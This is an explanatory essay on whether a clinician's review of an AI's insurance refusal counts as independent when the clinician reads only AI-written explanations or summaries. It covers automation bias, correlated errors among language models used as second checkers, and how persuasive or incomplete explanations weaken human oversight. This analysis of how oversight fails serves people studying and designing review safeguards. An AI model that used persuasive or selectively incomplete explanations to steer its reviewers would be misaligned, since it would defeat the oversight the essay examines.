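# Independent human review of AI recommendations when the reviewer relies on AI-generated explanations

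## The recommendation, the explanation and the meanings of "independent"

Many laws allow an AI system to influence a decision about a person only if a human reviews what the system recommends. US health insurers may use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, for example, but in a growing number of states a clinician has to review the case before the insurer refuses to pay. The clinician sees the software's recommendation and some explanation of it, often also written by an AI system, but seldom sees how the software works.

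Some of these laws explicitly require the reviewer to judge independently. The Arizona Legislature passed a bill with such a rule, which took effect on July 1, 2026, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. An insurer's medical director must personally review every refusal on grounds of medical necessity and "exercise independent medical judgment" each time. The director can't rely solely on someone else's recommendations. An AI-written summary of a patient's file is not, on its face, a recommendation, but it can influence a reader's decision just as strongly. Whether a director who reads only the summary has used independent judgment depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word in at least four different ways.

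### Why laws ask for human review

The obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors, and insurance probably has plenty to catch. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans refused 54% of requests for stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, and patients appealed 31% of the refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The insurers then reversed 43% of the appealed refusals, according to *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Reversal rates at individual insurers ranged from 14% to 86%.

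That 43% is not an error rate, because patients presumably appeal the refusals that look weakest. KFF also suggests that, in appeals over nursing facilities, an insurer may sometimes reverse a refusal just to keep the case from an outside reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's quality rating. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved. Still, many patients waited five or six days longer for care that the insurer ended up paying for.

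Another purpose of human review is to treat the person as an individual, which matters even where the software is accurate on average. Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances, and Alabama has a similar rule for AI in prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment), according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Human review also keeps somebody accountable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists accountability among the ethical reasons for oversight, along with the practical reason that a person can step in when the system fails.

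A review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A doctor who signs every refusal she receives gives the patient someone to complain about, but she catches no mistaken ones.

### From the recommendation to the decision

An AI system takes in the material of a case, such as medical notes and the insurer's coverage rules, and produces a recommendation, such as "refuse the claim". The recommendation's basis is the inputs, logic and evidence behind it. An explanation layer is any AI-generated text, highlighting or summary that comes between the reviewer and either the system or the original record. The reviewer reads it and then approves or overrides the recommendation.

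Explanation layers differ a lot in what they let a reader do. Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that most influenced the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that checks head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist can examine a highlighted region herself, but she has to work out why it looks suspect.

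Other systems retrieve similar past cases and show their outcomes. The reviewer can compare them with the current case, but the system chooses what counts as similar, and the past decisions may have been bad. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that tools trained on an insurer's past decisions can treat its denials as the correct answers.

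A language model can also write an explanation of its own recommendation, which reads like a colleague's note. The explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the recommendation, and merely plausible if it only convinces the reader. In other systems, a second model explains the first model's output. For example, a language model might receive the file and a number from a scoring system, then write a paragraph to accompany them. Unless the second model has access to the workings of the first, it can only reconstruct a reason that would fit the output.

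The last kind, a summary of the record, condenses the original material rather than explaining the recommendation, so it determines which facts the reviewer knows about before she starts to weigh them. Mello and colleagues report a concern that when AI tools assemble and summarise the evidence, medical reviewers come to a proposed refusal with a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses the more complex requests without an AI-curated summary. One paragraph of AI text can be both a summary and an argument, and the reader may not notice where the summary stops.

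### One case in four variants

In an invented case, a man of 71 has had a stroke, and his hospital asks his insurer to pay for inpatient rehabilitation, which involves several hours of therapy a day. The insurer's AI system recommends refusal on the grounds that he could not keep up with that much therapy. A physician at the insurer must approve or override the recommendation. According to a note in the patient's record from day three after the stroke, the therapist stopped after fifteen minutes because he was exhausted. According to a note from day seven, he managed two sessions of forty-five minutes. The AI's recommendation is wrong because it is based on the day-three note and does not take the later one into account.

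In variant A the physician sees only the recommendation and a paragraph written by a language model from the same supplier. In variant B the paragraph links each claim to the passage in the patient's record that supports it. In variant C she reads the record and writes down her view before seeing the AI's, a procedure known as judgement-first review. Variant D is like A except that the paragraph comes from another company's model.

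(The case assumes that the hospital has sent the therapists' notes themselves. That is generous. Insurers have no direct access to patients' medical records and rely on summaries, often by non-clinical staff at the hospital or practice, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.)

The physician in variant A reads that the patient tolerates only short sessions, and has no way to learn about day seven. In variant B, she can click on that claim and read a real note that supports it. The links would expose an invented or misquoted claim, but not an omission, because the explanation doesn't link to passages it leaves out. She also may not click at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign that the output was accurate. If she doesn't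 open the links, she has the same information as in variant A but more confidence in it.

In variant C she has read both notes before she sees the AI's opinion. The outcome in variant D depends on what the other company's model received, which she probably can't see. If it received only the recommendation and the stated reason, it will have rewritten the day-three note in better prose, but if it received the whole file, it may have mentioned day seven.

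### Four senses of "independent"

Institutional independence means that the reviewer has no stake in the outcome and does not answer to the people who build or run the system. IEEE 1012, a long-standing engineering standard for checking software and systems, calls for similar technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer (Ghanem, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). Some evidence suggests that the stake matters. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals worked with AI recommendations. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, even when the employer had left those interests implicit.

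Procedural independence means that the reviewer forms a judgement before she sees the AI's, and has the authority and the time to differ from it. All three conditions are necessary. The EDPS recounts that job advisers in Poland had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

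Evidential independence means that the reviewer has grounds for judging this case that do not all come from the AI. Her medical training gives her some such grounds, even in variant A, because it lets her notice when a refusal doesn't follow from the facts in the paragraph. But she can't use it to detect that the facts are incomplete.

Error independence is statistical. A reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's if her own judgement is wrong equally often when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, pay or refuse, and she is wrong in one case out of five. If her errors are independent, she approves 80% of the AI's sound recommendations and only 20% of its unsound ones, so her approval is evidence that a recommendation is sound. If she simply follows the AI, she approves every recommendation, and her approval is not evidence of soundness. Ghanem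 stresses that this independence is a property of a reviewer and an AI system together, not of either alone. The same physician's errors can be independent of one system's but overlap with another's.

| Variant | Institutional | Procedural | Evidential | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommendation and paragraph | No | No | Only her general medical knowledge | Unlikely |
| B: paragraph with links to the record | No | No | Partly, if she opens the links | Possible for misquotations, unlikely for omissions |
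| C: record first, then the AI's view | No | Yes, given time and authority | Yes | More likely, not guaranteed |
| D: paragraph from another company's model | No | No | Only her general medical knowledge, unless a second AI counts | Uncertain |

Every entry under "Institutional" is "no" because the physician works for the insurer in every variant. Variant C therefore gives her procedural and evidential independence but not institutional independence. KFF notes that patients with private coverage in the US can appeal to an external reviewer that is independent of the plan. If that reviewer received only the AI's paragraph from variant A, it would have only institutional independence. It would have no stake in the refusal, but it would not know what happened on day seven.

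Procedural independence can also occur without evidential independence. In a modified variant C, the physician first reads an AI summary of the record instead of the record itself. She still commits to a view before she sees the recommendation, with ample time and authority, but every fact she uses has reached her through an AI. Variant B is closer to the opposite if she opens the links. She then reads the therapist's own words, though the AI selected them, and she already knows what the system recommends. Ghanem writes that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer statistically independent of it. That seems likely, but it is a claim about human behavior, and measuring how far people shift takes an experiment.

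Variant C does not secure error independence either. Suppose the hospital forgot to send the day-seven note. The physician reads the file first, takes her time, and reaches the same wrong answer as the AI because both lacked that note. Her grounds did not come from the AI, but they were the same as the AI's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) models a worker who has her own evidence and receives a recommendation from an AI whose evidence partly overlaps with hers. If she overlooks the overlap, she counts the shared evidence twice. In the insurer's case, the physician would conclude from the AI's agreement that they must be right, when both had read the same note. In Bennouna's model, a more capable AI can make a worker who overlooks the overlap less accurate.

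Ghanem objects that the second company's model in variant D is a less independent second opinion than it looks, because two vendors' models usually learned from overlapping public data, so their mistakes aren't independent even though the companies are separate. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI systems that review AI-written code, explains the general problem using miss rates. If two checkers each miss a tenth of all faults and fail independently, about one fault in a hundred gets past both. The more their failures coincide, the closer that rate gets to one in ten. The paper adds that a reviewing model with no outside reference can only check the work against itself. The physician's outside reference is the record, which variant D does not give her.

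### Competence, authority and accountability

A leading stroke specialist in variant A is highly competent but has hardly any independent grounds, while a newly trained doctor in variant C has plenty but may misinterpret the notes. In the extreme case, a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin makes errors that are completely independent of the AI's, since she is wrong half the time whatever it recommends, but she approves half of the sound recommendations and half of the unsound ones. Error independence is useful only if the reviewer is right more often than chance.

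Authority is only part of procedural independence, though people easily mistake it for the whole. Faas and colleagues present a list by Sterz and co-authors of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize when she should, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted or drunk), and the intention to do the job properly. The list does not mention independence by name. The physician in variant A could arguably meet every requirement except knowledge, and she would feel fully in charge.

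Accountability means answering for the decision afterwards, and an organisation can assign it to anyone. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare data to claim back supposed overpayments, were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets led many of them to pass the notices on without proper review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a stricter condition, called tracing. A manager who is responsible for a system but does not understand it and cannot change it fails this condition. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of oversight, because it creates an illusion of control and leaves a human to take the blame.

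### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and co-authors, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which she follows a system's directive that she should not have followed. A physician who overlooks the patient's progress because the paragraph omits it makes an omission error, and when she then signs the refusal, she also makes a commission error.

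*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a different distinction, between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that she could easily have looked up. In the strong form, she knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The physician in variant B shows the weak form, which the article associates with negligence, if she never looks beyond the linked passages even though the full file is a click away. The physician in variant C shows the strong form if she has read the day-seven note and written "approve the stay", then drops her view when the AI's refusal appears, even though the refusal gives her no new reason. The weak form can hardly arise in variant A, because there is no contrary evidence within reach.

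The decision can turn out the same as if there were no reviewer. The EDPS uses Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally makes but a system in effect determines. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

Agreement with an AI is not by itself a sign of bias, and people can also give its advice too little weight. When Bennouna applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with AI help, the help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but users gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. If a system is right far more often than its reviewer, some deference is sensible. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two ways of deferring. In the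 first, the output of a demonstrably superior system should replace the user's own reasons. In the second, it should count as one reason among the user's others. Lange prefers the second, partly because it keeps people engaged and slows the loss of their expertise. In variant A, the physician has little choice between the two, since she has almost no reasons of her own about this patient to weigh with the AI's.

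## The argument that relying on an AI explanation ends independence

The physician in variant A knows nothing about her patient except what a language model wrote. One argument concludes that her review cannot be independent, however skilled and careful she is:

1. An independent review requires grounds that do not all come from the thing under review.
2. The reviewer's grasp of the basis comes wholly from the explanation layer.
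3. The explanation layer belongs to the thing under review, or shares its faults.
4. So the review is not independent.

This argument is about evidential independence. More time, more authority or a different employer would not answer it, because none of them would give the physician any new facts. The second half of premise 3 extends premise 1 slightly, since a source that only shares the AI's faults is not the thing under review. The extension seems fair, because such a source can't expose those faults either. The premises themselves are more open to dispute.

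### Everyone depends on someone

Premise 1 looks too demanding, because even experts take most of what they know from other people. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. A person can have good reasons to believe something simply because she has good reasons to think that someone else does, even if she can't assess or even understand the other person's reasons. Hardwig considered Kant's advice to think for oneself a "romantic ideal", and argued that anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with cruder and less rational beliefs.

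Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. If they can put their names to numbers they haven't checked, it is not obvious why the physician can't sign a refusal she hasn't checked.

Part of the answer is that premise 1 requires only that at least some of her grounds come from outside the AI. She can rely on laboratory results, textbooks and the therapists' notes without having produced any of them.

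Hardwig also defends deference only as rational, which is different from independent. He holds that when one person defers to another, the case for the belief is no stronger than it was before, and that a chain of deference has to end with somebody who has the evidence. He concedes that philosophers could dispute the first point, depending on what they count as evidence. The physicists each contributed something to the shared result, such as a measurement or a piece of equipment. A physician who approves a refusal because she thinks the AI probably had its reasons contributes nothing, so her approval does not strengthen the case for refusing.

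The objection is harder to answer if the AI is better than the physician at this kind of decision, as it may be, because she is then like a layperson dealing with an expert. Hardwig's rational layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert settle them, and perhaps the physician should defer too. That would be a reason to think the review pointless, and maybe to repeal the law that requires it, but it would not make the review independent.

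Hardwig also accepts that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument on its merits. So the kind of source a reviewer relies on matters more when she can check less for herself.

### A thermometer, a colleague and an advocate

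*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) uses the example of a thermometer to explain the distinction between a mere source of information and an informant, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. A thermometer is a mere source of information, so we ask whether it is well calibrated, not whether it is honest. We expect an informant, such as a colleague, to know what she is talking about, and we can challenge her as well as take her word.

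An advocate is also an informant, but she selects facts to support a conclusion fixed in advance. Every sentence in her brief may still be true. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the standard treatment of how laypeople can judge experts, cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, against 5% for reports sponsored by drug companies. Goldman points out that interests can bias an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere.

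The three differ in practice in how a reader can correct for their mistakes. She can compare the thermometer with another thermometer, ask how the colleague knows, and listen to the advocate's opponent.

People tend to treat an AI-written explanation like a note from a colleague. Petruzella observes that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, but don't respond this way to instruments such as thermometers. (The evidence is mostly introspection and the way companies design these products, and Petruzella's main subject is what AI systems say about their own inner states.) Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, think it is a mistake to treat AI explanations this way. If a washing machine keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take, its owner soon stops trusting the estimate, because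 she can see when the cycle ends. They argue that step-by-step reasons in fluent language encourage people to defer to the system as they would to an expert, without first checking its reliability against results.

Treating the AI as an instrument would be more sensible, but the physician may not be able to. She would need to learn which of its past recommendations were wrong, but most patients never appeal, and when one does, the physician who signed may not hear the outcome.

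The paragraph in variant A is structured most like an advocate's brief because the model was asked to support a recommendation already made, not because it has interests. A court deals with advocates by hearing both sides, but variant A presents only one, so the comparison with experts and instruments does not show that the review is independent. Premise 1 holds if it requires only some independent grounds, not complete self-reliance.

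### Believing an explanation and checking it

Contrary to premise 2, a reviewer can often check an explanation instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the AI had recommended refusal because the plan covers sixty days of rehabilitation and the patient has used all sixty. The physician can look up the limit in the plan and count the days in the billing history. Those records are then her grounds, and she has used the explanation only to find out where to look. It no longer matters who wrote the explanation, or even whether the stated reason produced the recommendation.

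An explanation can therefore work as testimony, if the reader believes it because of where it came from, or as an argument, if she checks the steps using her own knowledge and the record. Goldman makes a similar distinction between two ways in which an expert's argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In the direct way, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In the indirect way, he can't judge any of that, but he infers from how well the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject.

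Goldman thinks the indirect way can be legitimate, particularly in a debate where one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other never manages to reply. But he calls it a delicate matter, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. It is even more delicate with a language model, because the model writes fluently about cases it has got wrong, and in variant A it has no opponent to challenge it.

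So how much of the paragraph in variant A could the physician check as an argument? It has roughly three steps:

- The patient tolerates only short therapy sessions.
- Inpatient rehabilitation involves several hours of therapy a day.
- A patient who tolerates only short sessions could not keep up with that.

She can assess the second step using her general medical knowledge. She can also assess the third, and might object that stamina often improves in the days after a stroke. The first step is a fact about this man that she has to take on trust.

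The physician has the specialist knowledge but lacks the everyday facts. Goldman's laypeople may be able to follow everyday claims, such as where an eyewitness was standing, but they cannot follow specialist ones.

An argument can mislead even when every step checks out. Goldman notes that a layperson usually doesn't know the "defeaters" of an expert's argument, the further facts that would undermine it. The day-seven note is a defeater, and the physician would see its importance at once if anyone showed it to her. The links in variant B would let her verify the first step, but they don't lead to the note.

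The objection is partly right. "Wholly" is too strong, because even in variant A the reviewer applies her own medical knowledge to the basis of the recommendation. Premise 2 should be narrowed to the claim that her knowledge of *the facts of the case* comes wholly from the explanation layer. The argument would then hold for errors of fact, but not for errors of medical reasoning.

Some tools are designed to make this narrower premise false too. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation system in which reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The system then shows the two side by side and gives a reason for each AI result, with excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy clauses. A reviewer can verify the AI's claims without repeating the whole evaluation, and because she has already read the document, she may notice a passage that the excerpts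 leave out.

Access to the record doesn't mean people will use it, though. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people testing a tool for planning nurses' shifts. When the tool explained its advice, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were judging. The explanation seems to have replaced checking instead of adding to it. The study tested only one prototype, and the explanation did not significantly change how often people accepted the advice or how confident they felt, so perhaps it did no harm. Still, premise 2 can be true of a reviewer who has the whole record open on the same screen.

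### When a second expert adds support

The objection to premise 3 is that if the problem is the AI system explaining itself, something else could explain it instead. Variant D is an attempt at this. Whether it works depends on the conditions under which a second opinion adds anything to the first.

Goldman starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add no evidence beyond his own word, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion adds support only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

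The second expert can meet that condition in two ways. She can bypass the first expert, as when two people witness the same event separately. Or she can start from his reasons, think of possible defeaters that he never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. The second route means that reading the AI's explanation first does not automatically destroy a human reviewer's independence. A reviewer who looks for what the explanation is missing, and has some way to find it, can still add support.

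Jennifer Lackey disagrees with the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), sets out her 2013 argument with a story about a logic exam. A student who is cheating can see three answers. Anna has one answer, Beth and Chad have another, and Chad copied his from Beth. It seems obvious that Chad's answer shouldn't count. Lackey replies that it depends on how he copied:

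- If he double-checked Beth's answer, his agreement adds something.
- If he only satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, it still adds a little, because it is evidence that she is reliable.
- If he copied blindly, it adds nothing. But Lackey's explanation is that he formed his belief irrationally and so is not Beth's equal as a thinker. No special principle about dependence is needed.

*When experts disagree* (2006) likewise rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth, and finds his examples unconvincing.

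Barnett defends the principle with an imagined case. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, tells it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions all judge it male. Lackey's explanation doesn't apply, because everyone is rational and equally reliable, yet it would be absurd to be nearly certain that the chicken is male. The millions count as one opinion because they were always going to agree. Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty once you knew the other opinion.

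In human review, both sides agree that double-checking adds support and that blind copying doesn't. They disagree about reviewers like a physician who follows the insurer's system because she has read a good validation study of it. Lackey's view gives the physician's approval some weight, but the weight is the same for every patient because her approval shows only that she thinks well of the system. Anyone who knew her policy could have predicted her signature before the file arrived. Her approval is therefore hardly a reason to refuse this man's rehabilitation, though her vetting might be a reason for the insurer to buy the system.

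The physician in variant A who reads critically is a mixed case. She discriminates on medical reasoning, since she is more likely to approve a medically sound refusal than one that rests on bad medicine. But she is a non-discriminating reflector for omissions, through no fault of her own. If the paragraph leaves out a decisive note, she reads the same words as she would if the note did not exist, so she is just as likely to approve.

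### An explanation from another model

If the second company's model in variant D received only the recommendation and the stated reason, it is like the guru's follower, because it would have written an equally good paragraph for the opposite recommendation. If it received the whole file, it can assess the case without relying on the first system, and premise 3 then depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

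Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. Language models can also share errors with other kinds of AI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

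Changing supplier helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that used language models to judge product labels, the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But errors were still correlated enough that the project estimated 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the panel beat every individual judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar number of effective votes, but its best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

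Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is closer to what matters for variant D. They read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. This is because shared mistakes depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are. A more accurate second model may therefore be more useful than one that is merely different.

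None of these studies had a second model explain a medical refusal from a complete file. The mistake in the stroke case is an overlooked note, and a second model that read the whole file might well catch it. Premise 3 is too strong for such a model, because it probably shares some of the first model's faults but not all.

Adding a second model doesn't quite make the review independent, because the law requires a *human* reviewer. If the second model's explanation includes the day-seven note and the physician overrides the refusal, the outcome is good, but the model did the part that required independence. The physician was choosing between two AI accounts and had no way to check either. A legislature could decide that a second AI system is a good enough safeguard, but it would be a different safeguard from a medical director's own judgment.

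### Clerks, specialists and second opinions

The argument would be too broad if it disqualified everyone who works from somebody else's account. Judges read their clerks' memos, auditors rely on specialists, and doctors give second opinions after reading the first, yet people generally regard all of them as capable of independent judgement.

A clerk's memo filters a case much as an AI summary does, and a busy judge may rely on it heavily. But the clerk works for the judge, not either party. More importantly, each party has filed its own account and has a strong incentive to point out what the memo missed. The judge can also read the case file. If one party's lawyer had written the memo, the other party had never seen it, and the judge had nothing else to read, few people would call the resulting judgement independent. The physician in variant A is in roughly that position.

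The auditor's case is less obvious. An auditor who needs to know what a company's pension promises will cost may rely on an actuary whose calculations she could not reproduce. Auditing standards don't require her to reproduce them, but they do expect her to consider whether the specialist is competent and objective, and to test the data used in the calculation. They also treat a specialist hired by the auditor differently from one hired by the company she is auditing. So the auditor takes the method partly on trust and checks the inputs. The physician in variant A can judge the method but has to take the inputs on trust, which is worse when the error is in the inputs.

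A second medical opinion is the closest comparison, since the second doctor often knows what the first one concluded. She can also examine the patient and order new tests. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) followed 173 patients referred by their doctors to a Dutch university hospital for a second opinion. The hospital made a new diagnosis in 13% of cases and started a new treatment in 56%. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* found that specialists confirmed only a third of the original recommendations in a programme mainly for knee, spine, hip and shoulder problems.

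People who seek a second opinion presumably have doubts about the first, so these figures don't show how often first opinions are wrong in general. A different opinion also isn't necessarily a better one. But the figures do suggest that doctors giving second opinions don't simply follow the first.

Even so, doctors who give second opinions may hold back disagreements. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a review of the research, describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists who avoided reporting minor disagreements when giving second opinions, to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. These specialists had plenty of evidence of their own but lacked some institutional independence, which the argument about explanations doesn't address.

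The judge, the auditor and the second doctor all depend on an intermediary, but each can find facts that the intermediary left out. The argument applies to reviewers who can't find such facts, or who could but don't.

### What the argument defeats

The argument holds for Variant A on the question that decides the case, which is whether this man can manage the therapy. The physician has no grounds for an answer except those the AI gave.

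In variant B, the argument fails for any claim the reviewer checks against the linked passage. It still holds for anything the explanation omits, unless she also reads the rest of the file.

The argument does not apply to variant C, because the physician has read the record herself, which makes premise 2 false. She may still be wrong, or defer to the AI's recommendation when she sees it, but not because all her facts came from the AI. If she had read only an AI summary, the argument would apply.

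The argument rules out independence in variant D if the second model received only the recommendation and the stated reason. If it received the whole file, premise 3 is only partly true and the conclusion no longer follows. The physician would still have only testimony, though it would be better than in variant A.

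## Error independence: how much a reviewer's approval adds

The second model in variant D and the physician may both share some of the first model's faults. An insurer could partly measure how much this matters if it knew which of its AI's recommendations were wrong. It could then calculate how much a physician's approval adds, regardless of what she read or thought before signing.

### The arithmetic of an approval

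Let *p* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer approves a right one, and *w* the chance that she approves a wrong one. Wrong recommendations that she approves make up *pw* of all cases, and right ones that she approves make up (1 − *p*)*r*. The error rate among approved cases is therefore

*pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If *r* equals *w*, the expression reduces to *p*, so approved recommendations are wrong as often as unreviewed ones. *r* must exceed *w* for her approval to be evidence that a recommendation is sound.

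Suppose an insurer's AI recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong, so *p* is 0.10. The decision is yes or no, so overturning a wrong refusal always gives the right answer. The reviewer approves 95% of the 900 sound refusals and wrongly overturns the other 45. If *w* is 0.40, she also approves 40 of the wrong refusals and overturns the other 60. Of the refusals she approves, 4.5% are wrong, and total errors fall from 100 to 85 (40 missed and 45 wrongly overturned).

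If *w* is 0.90 instead, she catches only ten wrong refusals. Of the refusals she approves, 9.5% are wrong, slightly better than 10%. But total errors rise to 135, because she also overturns 45 sound refusals. Her approval still carries a little information, even though her review adds more errors than it removes. With these figures, her review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when *w* is 0.55, because she catches 45 wrong refusals and overturns 45 sound ones.

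This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a legislature may not. When the reviewer misses a wrong refusal, a patient goes without care he needs, and when she overturns a sound one, the insurer pays for care he doesn't need. If preventing one wrong refusal is worth more than four and a half unnecessary payments, even the reviewer who catches only ten wrong refusals is worth having.

The insurer can learn very little about a reviewer from her approval rate alone. The reviewer with an *r* of 0.95 and a *w* of 0.40 approves 895 of the 1,000 refusals. A reviewer with an *r* of 0.90 and a *w* of 0.85 also approves 895, but makes 175 errors instead of 85. To tell them apart, the insurer needs cases whose right answers it already knows, such as seeded errors.

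### What a persuasive explanation can do

A persuasive explanation may make a reviewer more willing to approve both sound and unsound recommendations, which would raise both *r* and *w*. How people actually respond has to be tested in experiments. The table shows some possible results for the same 1,000 refusals.

| Reviewer | *r* | *w* | Wrong among approved | Missed | Wrongly overturned | Total errors |
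|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Before the explanation | 0.95 | 0.40 | 4.5% | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Mildly persuaded | 0.99 | 0.70 | 7.3% | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Strongly persuaded | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.2% | 90 | 9 | 99 |

The strongly persuaded reviewer leaves 99 errors, only one fewer than there would be without review. She agrees with the AI in 98% of cases and hardly ever overturns a sound refusal, which an insurer could easily take as a sign that she and the AI are both working well.

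The mildly persuaded reviewer is a more awkward case because she makes fewer errors in total than she did before the explanation. Sound refusals outnumber unsound ones nine to one, so a rise of one percentage point in *r* prevents as many errors as a rise of nine points in *w* causes. But 70 patients now go without care they need, up from 40, and her signature gives each patient who receives a refusal less assurance that it is sound. An explanation that helped her distinguish sound refusals from unsound ones would raise *r* or lower *w* without making the other worse.

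### Twenty-seven programs

A reviewer can approve many wrong recommendations even if the AI has no influence on her, because the cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her. Software engineers have studied a version of this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if independently written programs also fail independently.

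*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on every program.

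Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others missed one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The programmers came from two universities, but the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both.

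They suggest two explanations that also bear on human review. One is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Ghanem describes a model of this by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose, for example, that half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and that an AI and a physician who never communicate are each wrong in 1% of the easy cases and 19% of the hard ones. Each is then wrong in 10% of cases overall. Both are wrong in about 18 cases out of 1,000, rather than the 10 expected if their errors were independent, because their errors cluster in the hard half.

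The other explanation is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. Something similar could happen at an insurer that corrects its AI whenever a physician notices a mistake. The AI would improve, but the remaining mistakes would increasingly be ones physicians don't notice, and *w* would rise even though nobody had become less careful.

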